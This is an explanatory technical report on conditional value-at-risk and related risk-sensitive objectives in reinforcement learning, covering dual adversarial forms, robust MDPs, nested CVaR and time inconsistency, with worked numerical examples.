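# CVaR and other risk-sensitive objectives as an adjustable middle ground between expected and worst-case return

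## Average, worst-case and tail objectives

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Almost every task involves chance, so the same agent earns different totals on different runs, and its designer must choose which summary of those totals to maximize. The usual choice is the average. A designer who worries about rare disasters can instead maximize the result under the worst conditions that seem possible. Risk-sensitive objectives fall between these two. The best known is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average total over the worst runs, with the designer choosing what fraction of all runs to include. Shrinking that fraction from one toward zero moves the objective from the ordinary average toward the worst case.

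### The decision process and three ways to score it

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent observes the current state s of its environment and picks an action a. It receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One run of the policy from start to finish is an episode, and the return of the episode is

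Z = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the transitions are random, Z is random too. Its probability distribution under a given policy is the return distribution, and a training objective has to boil that distribution down to one number.

Most algorithms for MDPs maximise the mean, E[Z] (Rigter, 2022, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). The mean is convenient to compute because the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow, so a planner can solve a long problem one step at a time. It also suits a system that will run many thousands of times, since good and bad runs cancel out. Rockafellar (2007) makes this point in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, but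 adds that many applications focus on the short run and involve serious risks. For example, it would be unacceptable for a building to meet its safety limit only on average.

Rigter gives two reasons against continuing to optimise mean return and adding a large negative reward for each kind of accident. Reward functions are already hard to design, and a badly chosen penalty can produce irrational behaviour. Penalties also make it less clear what the algorithm is optimising, especially where the original reward had a plain meaning such as money or travel time.

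The worst-case objective starts from doubt about the model itself. The designer writes down a set U of plausible MDPs and looks for the policy whose mean return is highest in the least favourable of them:

maximise over π the minimum over M in U of E_M[Z].

Minimax training pursues this goal by using a second learner as the adversary. Its advantage is that it doesn't require estimates of how likely each model is, but for the same reason it can produce an over-cautious controller. Suppose one policy has a mean return of 60 in nineteen candidate models and 5 in the twentieth, while another has a mean return of 10 in all twenty. The minimax rule selects the second policy, however unlikely the twentieth model is.

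The tail objective, CVaR, scores a policy by its average return over the worst fraction α of episodes under the nominal model, which is the environment or simulator as given. At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the lowest return that the nominal model allows. The minimax objective uses "worst case" differently, to mean the lowest mean return across a set of models. CVaR can also be written in this minimax form, as the mean return against an adversary who has a limited budget for changing the nominal model's probabilities.

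### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk at level α, or VaR_α(Z), is the α-quantile of the return, which separates the worst α fraction of episodes from the rest. CVaR_α(Z) is the average return over that worst fraction. Both measures come from finance, and CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and expected tail loss.

The definition seems to require finding the quantile first and averaging afterwards. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does both at once. For returns it reads

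CVaR_α(Z) = max over w of { w − (1/α) · E[(w − Z)₊] },

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number w is a trial threshold, and the second term charges for every episode that falls short of it, in proportion to the shortfall. Raising w by a small amount gains that amount directly and costs P(Z < w)/α times as much in extra shortfall. The gain and the cost balance when P(Z < w) = α, which is to say when w sits at VaR. With w at that point the expression reduces to the mean of the worst α fraction.

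A hypothetical delivery robot usually does well but crashes in one run out of ten. Its ten equally likely returns are −40, 10, 30, 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 65 and 65, with a mean of 40.

| Risk level α | Returns in the average | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 40 |
| 0.5 | −40, 10, 30, 40, 50 | 18 |
| 0.25 | −40, 10 and half of the 30 | −6 |
| 0.2 | −40, 10 | −15 |
| 0.1 | −40 | −40 |

The formula gives the same numbers. At α = 0.2 and w = 10, only the crash falls short, by 50, and it has probability 0.1. The expected shortfall is therefore 5, and the expression equals 10 − 5/0.2 = −15. At w = 30 it is again −15, while at w = 0 and w = 40 it is −20. Every threshold from 10 to 30 maximises the expression, because with so few outcomes any point in that gap separates the worst two from the other eight. This report uses the definitions in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk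 Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023), which take the upper end, so VaR at 0.2 is 30.

The row for 0.25 covers two and a half of the ten episodes, so one episode has to be split. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) defines CVaR to allow this, counting only the part of the boundary probability that is needed. Here the return of 30 gets half its weight, and the result is (−4 + 1 + 1.5)/0.25 = −6. Averaging every return up to and including 30 would give 0, and averaging only those below it would give −15. This matters in practice because any estimate from a finite batch of simulated episodes is discrete in the same way. Discreteness also means that lowering α eventually has no effect. With ten equally likely returns, every α at or below 0.1 gives the single worst return.

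For someone training a policy, the more useful half of the 1999 result is that w and the decisions can be optimised together. In an MDP, the policy with the highest CVaR is found by maximising w − (1/α)E[(w − Z)₊] over the pair (π, w). For any fixed w, this is an ordinary expectation of a transformed return. Rockafellar and Uryasev had portfolios in mind, where the loss is a linear function of the holdings. The joint problem is then convex, so every local optimum is global, and with sampled scenarios it reduces to linear programming. The identity still holds for a neural-network policy, but the joint problem is no longer convex, so a local optimum may not be global.

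### Coherence, and why VaR lacks it

VaR, which banking rules adopted early, marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes in the tail are. If the penalty for the robot's crash were 4,000 instead of 40, VaR at 0.2 would still be 30, but CVaR would fall from −15 to −1,995.

A second defect came out of the work of Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), who in *Coherent Measures of Risk* proposed four properties that any sensible measure should have. For a measure ρ applied to returns, where higher is better, they are:

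- Monotonicity: if Z₁ is at least as high as Z₂ in every possible outcome, then ρ(Z₁) ≥ ρ(Z₂).
- Translation: a guaranteed bonus of c raises the score by exactly c.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Superadditivity: ρ(Z₁ + Z₂) ≥ ρ(Z₁) + ρ(Z₂), so that combining two ventures never looks worse than the two scored apart. (For costs the inequality turns round, and the literature calls it subadditivity.)

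CVaR and the mean have all four properties, but VaR lacks the last. For example, two independent jobs might each earn 10 with probability 0.92 and lose 100 with probability 0.08. At α = 0.1, the VaR of each job is 10, because its chance of a loss is below 0.1, and the two scores add up to 20. But the chance that at least one job loses money is about 0.15, which is above 0.1, so the VaR of the total is −90. The total scores far worse than the two jobs scored separately, even though doing both spreads the risk. With CVaR, combining the jobs improves the score, because each job scores −78, which adds up to −156, while the total scores about −97.

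Another popular correction subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, but it breaks monotonicity, so a policy can score lower than another even if its return is never worse. For example, with a multiple of 1, a policy that always returns 0 scores 0. A policy that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20. A learner with this objective can therefore raise its score by discarding reward.

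The choice of risk measure matters more when the return distribution is skewed, as it is for a robot that usually succeeds but occasionally crashes. For normally distributed losses, VaR is coherent, and Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that minimising VaR, CVaR or variance at a binding target for mean return gives the same portfolio, as long as the tail is no more than half the distribution.

### Other points between the mean and the worst case

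CVaR ignores how far returns lie above the α-quantile. If the three returns of 65 rose to 650, CVaR at 0.2 would stay at −15. Rigter shows that several policies in one MDP can share the highest attainable CVaR, so he uses the mean to choose among them. The mean–CVaR mixture, (1 − λ)E[Z] + λCVaR_α(Z) with λ between 0 and 1, instead gives weight to both. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, its value for the ten returns is (40 − 40)/2 = 0.

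The entropic risk measure is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)], where β > 0 sets the degree of caution. It tends to the mean return as β goes to 0 and to the worst return as β grows. The ten returns score about 34 at β = 0.01 and about −17 at β = 0.1. Because of the exponential, changing the units of reward has the same effect as changing β. The measure is therefore not positively homogeneous, so it is not coherent.

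Distortion measures generalise CVaR by allowing other weightings of the quantiles. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) defines CVaR at level α as the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α, so each quantile in the worst α fraction gets the weight 1/α and the rest get none. A distortion function can replace these weights with any others that add up to 1. If the weights fall steadily from the bad quantiles to the good ones, the objective is risk-averse but still gives good outcomes some weight. The Wang measure, which Rigter lists among the coherent ones, is of this type.

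### Two sources of uncertainty

All these formulas take the return distribution as given, and its spread can come from two sources. Aleatoric risk is variation that comes from chance in the environment. Suppose a warehouse robot crosses an aisle where engineers know from long records that a person steps out in one crossing out of ten. The next crossing would remain uncertain even with more records. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the warehouse has just laid a new floor, its grip is a fixed number that the engineers do not know but could learn from an afternoon of braking tests.

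The worst-case and tail objectives, in their basic forms, address different risks. A minimax policy guards against the slipperiest floor in the set, but it is scored by its mean return on each floor, so the objective ignores how much results vary from run to run. A policy with a high CVaR in one simulator guards against unlucky crossings under the grip that the simulator assumes. If that assumption is wrong, the CVaR may be an average over the wrong tail. The worst-case method has an advantage here because, as Rockafellar notes, it does not need a probability measure. The probabilities of rare events are usually the ones that a designer knows least well.

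### Signs and levels

Papers on CVaR differ in whether the random quantity is a loss or cost to minimise or a reward to maximise and, independently, in whether the level is the probability of the bad tail or of the rest of the distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev use losses and levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which correspond to tails of 10%, 5% and 1%. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) uses the same convention. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) also uses costs, but in its notation a small α means a small tail.

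| Source | Random quantity | Level for the worst tenth | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | 0.9 | lower |
| Chow and colleagues | cost | 0.1 | lower |
| Hau and colleagues | reward | 0.1 | higher |

α and 1 − α are easy to confuse, even within one paper. Chow and colleagues describe VaR in words as the 1 − α quantile of the cost, but their formula gives the α-quantile.

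From here on, Z is a return, so higher is better, and CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. Results stated for losses are converted by flipping the sign, and a level β that measures the good part of the distribution becomes α = 1 − β. For the ten returns above, a CVaR of +15 at level 0.8 in the 1999 convention is −15 at level 0.2 here.

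## Why maximising CVaR is the same as facing an adversary with a budget

The delivery robot's ten returns have a CVaR of −6 at α = 0.25. Suppose an adversary can multiply the probability of each return by any factor between 0 and 1/α = 4, as long as the new probabilities add up to 1. The adversary gets the lowest mean return by multiplying the probabilities of −40 and 10 by 4 and that of 30 by 2, and setting all the others to zero. The three probabilities are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the mean return is −16 + 4 + 6 = −6, the same as the CVaR. CVaR is therefore also the ordinary mean return after an adversary has made the probabilities as unfavourable as the limit of 1/α allows.

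### The dual form

Let ω be one possible outcome and ξ(ω) the factor by which the adversary multiplies its probability. The dual form of CVaR, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, state for returns, is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], subject to 0 ≤ ξ(ω) ≤ 1/α for every ω, and E[ξ] = 1.

The last condition keeps the total probability at 1. The literature calls the set of permitted factors the risk envelope.

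The formula follows from the threshold expression of Rockafellar and Uryasev. Because ξ averages 1, E[ξZ] = w − E[ξ(w − Z)] for any threshold w. Replacing w − Z with its positive part can only lower the right-hand side, and replacing ξ with its ceiling of 1/α can only lower it further. Therefore

E[ξZ] ≥ w − (1/α) · E[(w − Z)₊].

The maximum of the right-hand side over w is CVaR, so no permitted reweighting can lower the mean below CVaR. The mean equals CVaR under the reweighting that multiplies the probabilities of outcomes below VaR by 1/α, those of outcomes above VaR by 0, and those of outcomes at VaR by whatever factor brings the total probability to 1.

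The adversary multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor ξ between 0 and 1/α, so it can remove any good outcome entirely but can make a bad one at most 1/α times as likely. At α = 1, every factor has to equal 1, so CVaR is the mean. As α approaches 0, the upper limit on ξ grows without bound and CVaR approaches the worst case.

### One budget for the whole episode

In an MDP, an outcome is a whole trajectory of states x₀, x₁, …, x_T, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along the way. Chow and colleagues used this to turn the dual form into a statement about errors in the model. Once the policy is fixed, the environment moves from state to state with probabilities P_t(x_t | x_{t−1}). At each step the adversary multiplies these by factors δ_t(x_t | x_{t−1}), chosen so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. Its budget η limits the product of the factors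 along every trajectory:

δ₁(x₁ | x₀) · δ₂(x₂ | x₁) · … · δ_T(x_T | x_{T−1}) ≤ η.

Proposition 1 of their paper, converted from costs to returns, says that

CVaR at level 1/η of Z = min over permitted δ of E_P̂[Z],

where P̂ is the perturbed model. An adversary with a budget of 10 therefore corresponds to the average of the worst tenth of episodes.

The proof expands the expectation under P̂ into a sum over trajectories. Each term multiplies the trajectory's nominal probability, its return and the product of the factors. That product is a single weight on the trajectory that lies between 0 and η and averages 1 under the nominal probabilities, so it satisfies the conditions of the dual form with α = 1/η.

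The logs of the factors along a trajectory can add up to at most log η, so whatever part of the budget the adversary uses at one step is no longer available at the next. If it divides a budget of η = 10 evenly over 100 steps, each factor can be at most 10^(1/100), or about 1.023.

A rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary choose the worst case separately at every state and step, with no shared budget. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this assumption is appealing because standard fixed-point algorithms can then compute optimal policies efficiently. Chow and colleagues point out that robust problems without it are NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known for all of them. But finding the worst case for one fixed policy under the trajectory budget is easy, because one can simulate the policy in the nominal model and average the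 worst α fraction of returns without constructing an adversary.

### Three coin flips

Suppose an episode consists of three fair coin flips, each of which pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with no actions to choose. The mean return is 1.5 and the worst return is 0. The worst half of the eight equally likely sequences contains TTT, which returns 0, and TTH, THT and HTT, which return 1 each. CVaR at 0.5 is the mean of these four returns, 0.75.

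In the dual form with η = 2, the adversary doubles the probability of those four sequences, from 1/8 to 1/4, and removes the other four. It has to do this one flip at a time. Three of the four remaining sequences begin with tails, so the first flip must give tails with probability 3/4. After tails, two of the three remaining sequences continue with tails, so the second flip must give tails with probability 2/3. After heads, only HTT remains, so tails is certain.

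In *ACReL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) give the rule for updating the budget. After each step, the adversary's remaining budget is its previous budget divided by the factor it applied to the probability of the outcome that occurred.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Budget left | New probability of tails | Factor on tails | Factor on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
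| T | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| H | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TT | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| TH or HT | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

After two tails, the adversary has used its whole budget, so it must leave the last coin fair. On all four sequences that can still occur, the three factors multiply to exactly 2. The mean return is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, as the proposition requires.

The budget rises from 2 to 4 if the first flip is heads. But as Godbout and colleagues note, the adversary can't raise its budget on purpose, because the budget rises only after an outcome that the adversary had made less likely. Here the average budget after the first flip is 3/4 × 4/3 + 1/4 × 4 = 2, the same as before.

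Limits on single flips give different results. If the adversary can double a probability at every step, it makes tails certain each time and the mean return is 0. The factor on TTT is 8, four times what a trajectory budget of 2 allows. A limit of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, on each flip keeps every product at or below 2. But then the probability of tails can't exceed 0.63, and the mean only falls to about 1.11. The adversary is too weak under this limit because it can't offset a larger factor on one flip with a smaller factor on another.

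### What the adversary has to remember

In the table, the last coin is fair after TT but certain to land tails after HT, although the latest flip is tails in both cases. If the state of the game is just the latest flip, a factor written as δ₃(x₃ | x₂) must be the same after both, so the notation of Chow and colleagues can't express the adversary that attains CVaR.

The gap lies in one step of their proof, which replaces the product of the factors with an arbitrary weight on the trajectory. Every product of permitted factors is a permitted weight, but to turn an arbitrary weight ξ back into factors, the adversary generally has to know the history:

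δ_t(x_t | x₀, …, x_{t−1}) = E[ξ | x₀, …, x_t] / E[ξ | x₀, …, x_{t−1}].

These factors multiply to ξ because each numerator cancels the next denominator. In the coin game, the four sequences that start with tails have weights 2, 2, 2 and 0, which average 3/2, so the first factor on tails is 3/2. The two sequences that start with TT both have weight 2, so the second factor is 2 divided by 3/2, or 4/3.

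How much the memory matters can be worked out for this game:

| Adversary | Lowest mean return |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| factor of at most 2^(1/3) on each flip | 1.11 |
| product of at most 2, biases fixed in advance | 1 |
| product of at most 2, sees only the last flip | 0.875 |
| product of at most 2, sees the number of heads so far | 0.75 |
| factor of at most 2 on each flip | 0 |

An adversary that must choose all three biases in advance does best by making one flip always land tails and leaving the other two fair. An adversary that sees only the previous flip can follow the optimal plan for the first two flips, but must then use a fair coin after HT as well as after TT.

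The adversary doesn't need the full history here. The weight that attains CVaR depends only on the final return, and the probability of each final return depends on the current state, the time and the reward collected so far. If the state includes the time and the running return, the proposition holds in its original notation, as long as the policy also depends only on that state. Godbout and colleagues instead let their adversary observe the remaining budget, which also distinguishes TT from HT.

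### The policy comes first

The equality holds for each fixed policy, so maximising both sides over policies gives a minimax problem in which the designer commits to a policy and the adversary then finds the worst perturbation for that policy. If a robot's policy is to go through a busy aisle, the adversary makes people step out more often. If the robot takes a ramp instead, the adversary uses its budget to make slips more likely.

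The order in which the agent and the adversary choose matters. Hau and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose its actions separately for each perturbation, the result can exceed the CVaR of every real policy. This undermines a popular dynamic-programming method for CVaR. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the method's errors to a mismatch between two ways of evaluating the same policy.

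For the equivalence to hold, the adversary must also be able to change the probabilities of the policy's own random choices. Suppose a policy picks with equal probability between two routes, one of which always returns 0 and the other 10. Its mean is 5 and its CVaR at 0.5 is 0. To lower the mean to 0, the adversary must double the chance that the policy picks the bad route. An adversary that can change only the environment leaves the mean at 5. Chow and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only deterministic policies. The adversary of Godbout and colleagues alters state transitions but not the choice of action, so it may be unable to push the mean of a randomised policy down to its CVaR. For the same reason, the adversary must be able to change the probabilities of any random starting states or rewards.

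### Which model errors the budget covers

The equivalence guarantees that if the real environment never makes a trajectory more than η times as likely as the nominal model does, the policy's mean return in deployment is at least its nominal CVaR at 1/η. For example, suppose the three coins actually land tails 60% of the time. The sequence whose probability grows by the largest factor is three tails, which becomes 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 times as likely as under the nominal model. This is within a budget of 2, and the real mean of 1.2 is above the guaranteed 0.75.

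The guarantee weakens quickly when a small error repeats at every step. With four flips of the same coin, the largest factor is 2.07, which is already over the budget. With 100 flips, it is about 80 million. The nominal mean is then 50 and CVaR at 0.5 is about 46, but the real mean is 40. The designer would have needed an α of about 0.06 to bring CVaR down to 40. A budget on whole trajectories therefore suits a few large errors better than a small persistent one, such as a motor that is always slightly weaker than in the simulator.

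However large its budget, the adversary can't make an outcome possible if the nominal model gives it zero probability, because any multiple of zero is zero. If the real coin can land on its edge, for a loss of 10, and the model leaves this out, lowering α will not prepare the policy for it. The adversary can make rare outcomes more likely, but only up to a limit. With η = 10, it can raise the chance of a crash from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 1,000.

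Chow and colleagues computed a cautious policy (α = 0.11) and a risk-neutral one (α = 1) for crossing a grid of obstacles, then tested both on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved to a neighbouring cell. The cautious policy failed in 5 of 400 runs and the risk-neutral one in more than 120. The proposition can't explain this result, because a moved obstacle causes crashes in cells where the original map made them impossible. More likely, the cautious policy already kept further from obstacles because of the grid's random slips, and the extra distance also helped when the obstacles moved.

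If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, only one trajectory is possible, so its factor must be 1 and CVaR equals the mean at every α. A policy trained in a noise-free simulator with a fixed starting state therefore gains no robustness from the CVaR objective, however wrong the simulator's friction or masses are. This is why Godbout and colleagues assume random transitions. A designer can also draw the uncertain quantities at random at the start of each episode. Rigter and colleagues prove a version of the proposition for this case, in which the adversary splits one budget between making bad models more likely and making bad transitions more likely within each model.

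### Adding a limit on model error to CVaR

A designer who wants protection from both bad luck and a wrong model can maximise the lowest CVaR at level α across a set of models. If the set consists of every model that multiplies the probability of each whole trajectory by at most κ, that lowest CVaR equals the nominal model's CVaR at level α/κ.

To see this, let P be the nominal distribution over trajectories, P̃ the distribution in the wrong model, and Q the one that results when CVaR's own adversary reweights P̃. The first change multiplies probabilities by at most κ and the second by at most 1/α, so Q is at most κ/α times P. Conversely, the two changes together can produce any Q within that limit. One suitable model in between is

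P̃ = αQ + (1 − α)R, with R = (κP − αQ)/(κ − α).

R is a valid distribution because αQ never exceeds κP. Q is at most P̃/α, since P̃ contains αQ, and a line of algebra shows that P̃ is at most κP. At α = 1, P̃ is Q. For the coin game with α = 0.5 and κ = 2, the combined level is 0.25 and the score is 0.5.

Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, reach the same formula, α/K, but their limit K applies to each transition, not to the whole trajectory. The two limits are the same in a one-step episode, but over several steps the factors multiply and the formula fails. With K = 2, the adversary in the coin game can make all three flips land tails, which gives a CVaR of 0 at every level, while the formula gives 0.5. Over T steps, the adversary can raise a trajectory's probability by a factor of up to K^T, so in general the robust score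 is only guaranteed to be at least the CVaR at α/K^T, which soon becomes the worst-case return as T grows.

This difference matters in Ni and Lai's grid experiment, which used α = 0.48 and K = 2 and therefore planned at level 0.24. At that level, the adversary can raise the probability of a whole trajectory by a factor of about 4.2. The uncertainty set in the problem statement allows a doubling at every move, on a route of at least 48 moves. The resulting policy is more cautious than the one for 0.48, but it isn't robust to all the changes the set allows. Ni and Lai also define a measure, NCVaR, in which the limit varies with the state and action.

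### Other risk measures and their adversaries

Other risk measures have adversaries too, with different restrictions. Several of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)].

The entropic risk measure corresponds to an adversary that can choose any Q as long as it creates no new outcomes, but pays for the distance:

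−(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)] = min over Q of { E_Q[Z] + (1/β) · KL(Q‖P) }.

The adversary wants the total to be low, so a larger divergence counts against it. Raising β increases caution because it makes divergence cheaper.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) replaces the penalty on the adversary with a hard limit. Hau and colleagues give its dual form for rewards as the lowest mean over all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/α). *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) links the two forms by proving that the risk parameter acts as the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, which is the penalty per unit of KL divergence at which the adversary would stop at the limit without being forced to.

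| Objective | Restriction on the adversary | Score for three flips |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α | factor of at most 1/α on every trajectory | 0.75 at α = 0.5 |
| Entropic risk | payment of (1/β) · KL(Q‖P) | 1.14 at β = 1 |
| EVaR at α | KL(Q‖P) of at most log(1/α) | 0.52 at α = 0.5 |
| Soft robust MDP | payment at every step | 1.14 with KL, β = 1 and no discounting |

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α, because its adversary can do anything that CVaR's can. If no factor exceeds 1/α, the average of their logs can't exceed log(1/α). EVaR's adversary can also exceed 1/α on a few trajectories if it compensates with lower factors on others. In the coin game, it can give TTT about 4.5 times its nominal probability, while CVaR's adversary can give it at most 2 times. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures* (Ni, 2025) places both in a wider class, with one risk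 measure for each way of measuring divergence.

The last row of the table comes from Zhang, Hu and Li (2024), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*. In their model the adversary may use any transition probabilities P̂ at any step, but each departure from the nominal P adds a penalty D(P̂, P) to the agent's score. The value of a policy then satisfies

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · [ R(s, a) + γ · min over P̂ of { E_P̂[V(s′)] + D(P̂, P) } ].

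They prove that this equals a risk-sensitive value in which a convex risk measure replaces the average over next states. Convex risk measures include the coherent ones and others, such as entropic risk, that lack positive homogeneity. If D is (1/β) times the KL divergence, the inner minimum is the entropic risk of the next state's value. If D is zero inside a chosen set and infinite outside it, the model becomes an ordinary robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set.

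This is a nested risk measure, applied again at every step, so its adversary differs from CVaR's in two ways. The average over the policy's actions lies outside the risk measure, so the policy's random choices don't count as risk. The worst-case transition probabilities also depend only on the current state and action, because the adversary is penalised for each change as it makes it and has no budget to carry forward.

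## Risk over a whole episode and risk at every step

A planner can maximise the mean return one step at a time, working backwards from the end, because the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent reaches. Static CVaR, which applies the risk measure once to the return of the whole episode, doesn't have this property. A planner can either use a modified objective that does have it or have the agent track an extra number from step to step.

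### Why the best plan changes on the way

An example from Hau and colleagues shows the problem. An episode starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, the agent receives 200. On tails, it has to choose one of three actions, labelled here as safe, middle and bold.

| Action after tails | Return | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| middle | −100 or 400, equally likely | 150 | −100 |
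| bold | −600 with probability 0.25, otherwise 600 | 300 | 0 |

Before the toss, with α = 0.5, the best plan is to take the middle action if the coin lands tails. A quarter of all episodes then return −100 and the rest of the worst half return 200, so CVaR is 50. The other two plans each score 0. But if the coin lands tails and the agent then applies CVaR at 0.5 to the rest of the episode, the middle action scores −100 and the other two score 0, so the agent would drop its own plan. This conflict is called time inconsistency.

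Before the toss, the safe action fills the worst half of outcomes with returns of 0. The middle action puts only its losses there, and the rest of that half consists of returns of 200. After tails, a return of 200 is no longer possible, so the middle action loses that advantage.

For a similar reason, the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier, even though the environment is Markov. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 100 with equal probability and then reaches the same state either way. There it can take a certain 50 or a gamble that pays 0 or 120 with equal probability. At α = 0.75, the best policy gambles after the 0 and takes the certain 50 after the 100, which gives a CVaR of 90. A policy that ignores the first reward can reach only 83, by always taking the 50. After the 0, every possible total lies in the part of the distribution that CVaR averages, so the agent should take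 the gamble, which has the higher mean. After the 100, the certain 50 brings the total to 150, which is the VaR. A higher total would not raise CVaR, so the gamble could only lower it.

### Nested CVaR

Nested CVaR avoids the inconsistency by applying the measure again at every step. Its Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow, is

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(s′)] },

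where s′ follows the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a). The best action depends only on the current state (and on the time, if episodes have a fixed length), and the agent never has a reason to revise it.

Writing CVaR in its dual form turns the equation into

V(s) = max over a of min over P̂ of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′)V(s′) }, subject to P̂(s′) ≤ T(s′ | s, a)/α for every s′.

This is the Bellman equation of a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, because the limit on P̂ at each step does not depend on the adversary's earlier choices. In *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, Osogami (2012) proved an equivalence of this kind for objectives that apply certain coherent risk measures at every step.

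Chow and colleagues call nested risk very conservative because the worst can happen at each step. In the three-coin game at α = 0.5, the nested score is 0, compared with 0.75 for static CVaR. The nested α is also hard to interpret because it isn't a fraction of episodes. If an engineer halves a simulator's time step and keeps α the same, the adversary acts twice as many times.

Nested CVaR can also be higher than static CVaR. Suppose a fair coin leads either to a certain 0 or to a gamble that loses 100 with probability 0.25 and otherwise wins 100. At α = 0.5 the gamble's own CVaR is 0, so both branches have value 0 and the nested score is 0. But static CVaR is −25, because the worst half of all episodes contains every loss of 100 and no wins. The static adversary produces this score by making the gamble half as likely and then making the loss certain, which multiplies the probability of losing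 within the gamble by 4. The nested adversary can't multiply a probability by more than 2 at any step, even if it left the probabilities unchanged at earlier steps. So a nested score at α is not a guaranteed lower bound on the static score at the same α, although it is usually lower in long episodes with risk at every step.

Entropic risk avoids this problem if there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so applying the measure at every step gives the same number as applying it once to the total return.

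### Adding the running return to the state

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed that a planner can still optimise static CVaR by working backwards if the state includes the running total. Their approach starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula, in which the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall E[(w − Z)₊] once the threshold w is fixed.

Let b be the amount that the agent still needs to reach the threshold. It starts at w, and after a reward r it becomes (b − r)/γ, where the division allows for the discounting of later rewards. If D(s, b) is the smallest expected shortfall from state s, then

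D(s, b) = min over a of γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · D(s′, (b − R(s, a))/γ),

and at the end of the episode D equals b if b is positive and 0 otherwise. The best CVaR from the starting state s₀ is the maximum over w of w − D(s₀, w)/α.

In the gambling example, the best threshold is 150. After a first reward of 0, the agent still needs 150. The certain 50 leaves a shortfall of 100, while the gamble leaves 150 or 30, which averages 90, so gambling is better. After a first reward of 100, the agent needs only 50, so the certain payment leaves no shortfall. The policy therefore needs no memory beyond the pair (s, b).

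The difficulty is computational, because b is continuous and its range depends on the rewards and the length of the task, so there is no standard grid for it. Chow and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm of this type that had to solve a non-convex program through a sequence of linear approximations and had a guarantee only in the limit.

### Adding a running risk level

Chow and colleagues used a different extra number, the running risk level y, which always lies between 0 and 1. They started from a theorem by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler about a fixed policy. It splits the CVaR at level y in one state into CVaRs at other levels in the next states:

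CVaR_y(Z | s) = min over ξ of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_yξ(s′)(Z | s′),

where Z is now the return still to come, without the immediate reward and one factor of γ. The factors ξ(s′) are the adversary's factors from the dual form, and y is the reciprocal of its remaining budget, so no factor can exceed 1/y. The running level also has a meaning in terms of episodes. For a fixed policy, the running level in a state is the fraction of the episodes passing through it that belong to the worst α overall. If the agent in the coin-toss example always takes the middle action and α is 0.5, the running level after tails is 0.5, because half of the tails episodes (those that return −100) are in the worst half of all episodes.

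To find a policy as well, Chow and colleagues put a maximum over actions in front. Their value iteration repeats the update

V(s, y) ← max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, yξ(s′)) }

until the values settle. When the agent then acts, it starts with y = α, takes the action that attains the maximum, observes the next state s′ and replaces y with yξ(s′). Each round of updates shrinks the distance between any two candidate value functions by at least the factor γ, so the procedure converges. And because yV(s, y) is convex in y, the inner minimisation is tractable, and the planner can interpolate between a finite set of levels with bounded error.

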